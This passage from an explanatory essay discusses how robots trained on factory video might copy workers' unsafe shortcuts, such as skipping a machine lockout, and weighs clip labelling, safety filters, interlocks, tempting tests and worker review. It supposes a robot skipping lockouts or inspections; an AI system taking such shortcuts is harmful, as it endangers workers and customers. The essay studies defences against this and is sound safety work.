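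In these tests, a failure meant that the robot didn't finish its task, and the most useful failures came from the robot being steered. A worker skipping a lockout involves neither an unfinished task nor a steered robot, so the experiment doesn't show that factory footage would help a critic as much. It does support keeping such clips and labelling them.

Developers should use the labelled clips to train the critic or the reward model and keep them out of the data that the policy copies, so that the policy learns neither the shortcut nor anything broader from the captions. Separating the two sets would take little work once the labels exist. Labelling also makes mistakes easier to reverse than deletion does, because a developer who later learns that the power was off can change the label but may be unable to recover a deleted clip.

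### Limits outside the policy

Other protections try to stop the robot from acting on anything dangerous the policy may have learned. *SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learns a household task from a single video of a person. Its safety checks are networks trained in simulation, each predicting one kind of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a dropped object. The robot considers several movements close to the person's and takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. If they all look too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries another way.

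Across seven tasks, 13.4% of the robot's actions were unsafe when it copied the person directly, and 14.2% when it explored without the checks. With the checks, the figures were 0.5% and 0.6%. In one case the robot predicted that copying a person's grip on a saucepan would drive its arm into the edge of the sink, so it picked up the pan from above. The checks also blocked some safe movements, which reduced success on parts of some tasks.

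Bahety and colleagues chose the kinds of failure in advance, and all of them are physical. A robot that reaches smoothly into a live machine doesn't collide with anything until the machine starts. Other filters have the same gap. *VLSA* (2025) adds a layer that corrects a robot's movement only when it risks a collision. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes a filter that changes each movement as little as possible to keep the robot's hand clear of obstacles, and makes an emergency stop if it can't. Agia developed monitors that look for erratic actions or a lack of progress, but a robot that skips the lockout and quickly clears the jam would show neither.

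An interlock, a device that prevents a dangerous action until some condition is true, would be simpler and more dependable. The robot's controller could refuse to move the arm through the machine's opening until a sensor reports that the power is off, no matter how often the workers in the training footage had skipped the lockout. The sensor should measure the power itself, because a check for a padlock could pass when the padlock is on the wrong switch, just as a scan of a copied barcode can pass when the patient isn't there.

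Limits on speed and force reduce the harm when a robot hits someone, whatever its policy has learned. But they don't prevent shortcuts that cause harm later. A robot can skip an inspection while staying within both limits, and a faulty part it misses may not fail until months after leaving the factory. Somebody would have to build a separate check, such as a conveyor that won't release a part until it has been measured.

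### Tests that tempt a robot to skip a step

A robot may follow the procedure only when doing so is easy, so a useful test would make the shortcut attractive. For the lockout, the tester could put the padlock out of easy reach, let boxes pile up behind the jam, darken the windows as on a night shift or park a tool trolley beside the machine. The machine would have no power during the test, but its panel would show that it did. In some trials the padlock should be missing, so that the right response is to stop and ask for help.

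If a robot cleared 300 such jams without skipping a lockout, the tester could be 95% confident that it skips fewer than 1% of them. At a rate of 1%, a fleet of 1,000 robots, each clearing three jams a day, could still skip up to 30 lockouts a day. Tests alone therefore can't justify removing the interlock, though they could show whether a batch of training data has made a robot worse. The tester would also need to repeat them after every policy update.

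The test should include cases where skipping the step is correct, such as when an electrician has already isolated the machine. The tester therefore has to decide which omissions are acceptable.

### Who should judge a shortcut?

Written rules are a natural starting point, but they are often simplified before they are used with a model. In *General Hazard Detection*, Ng, Lim and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 3,006 images from roads, building sites and warehouses, labelled by whether each scene complies with particular safety rules. Annotators could judge only what was visible in the image. The researchers also removed clauses containing "except" or "unless" so that people and models could apply the rules consistently. This simplification is reasonable for a benchmark, but a filter built this way would mark a sensible exception as a violation.

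An employer knows more about the site but gains from faster work, and a developer may know neither the machine nor the trade. The people who do the job are best placed to explain an exception. *IndEgo* shows one way to ask them. Its participants, who ranged from beginners to experts, said what they were thinking as they worked, including when they were unsure or had made a mistake. They then labelled their own recordings, and a second person reviewed the labels.

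Up to three participants separately labelled the same three hours of footage. They agreed almost perfectly on the main steps, scoring 0.97, where 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much less on small actions, scoring 0.25, or 0.54 after the researchers grouped similar words. For example, one person wrote "hold metal bar" where another wrote "assist coworker". Reviewers could therefore probably agree on whether a lockout took place, but might describe the reason for skipping it quite differently.

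It would be practical to show a machinist a few of her clips soon after they are recorded, in paid time, and ask why she left out a step. Talking through an entire shift would be more tiring, and factory noise might drown out her words. Someone from another workshop should also see the clips, because the machinist may no longer notice a habit that everyone around her shares. A safety specialist who answers to neither the production manager nor the developer could then decide whether a robot may copy what she does.

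The participants in *IndEgo* had little to fear from admitting a mistake to researchers. A factory worker risks more by admitting one. If her employer also used a system like MonitorVLM-v2 to catch people breaking rules, she would find it harder to believe a promise that she won't be disciplined.

Her explanation could also improve the robot in a way that sorting clips can't. If she says she skipped the lockout because the electrician had cut the power at the panel, the developer learns that the robot needs a signal from the panel.
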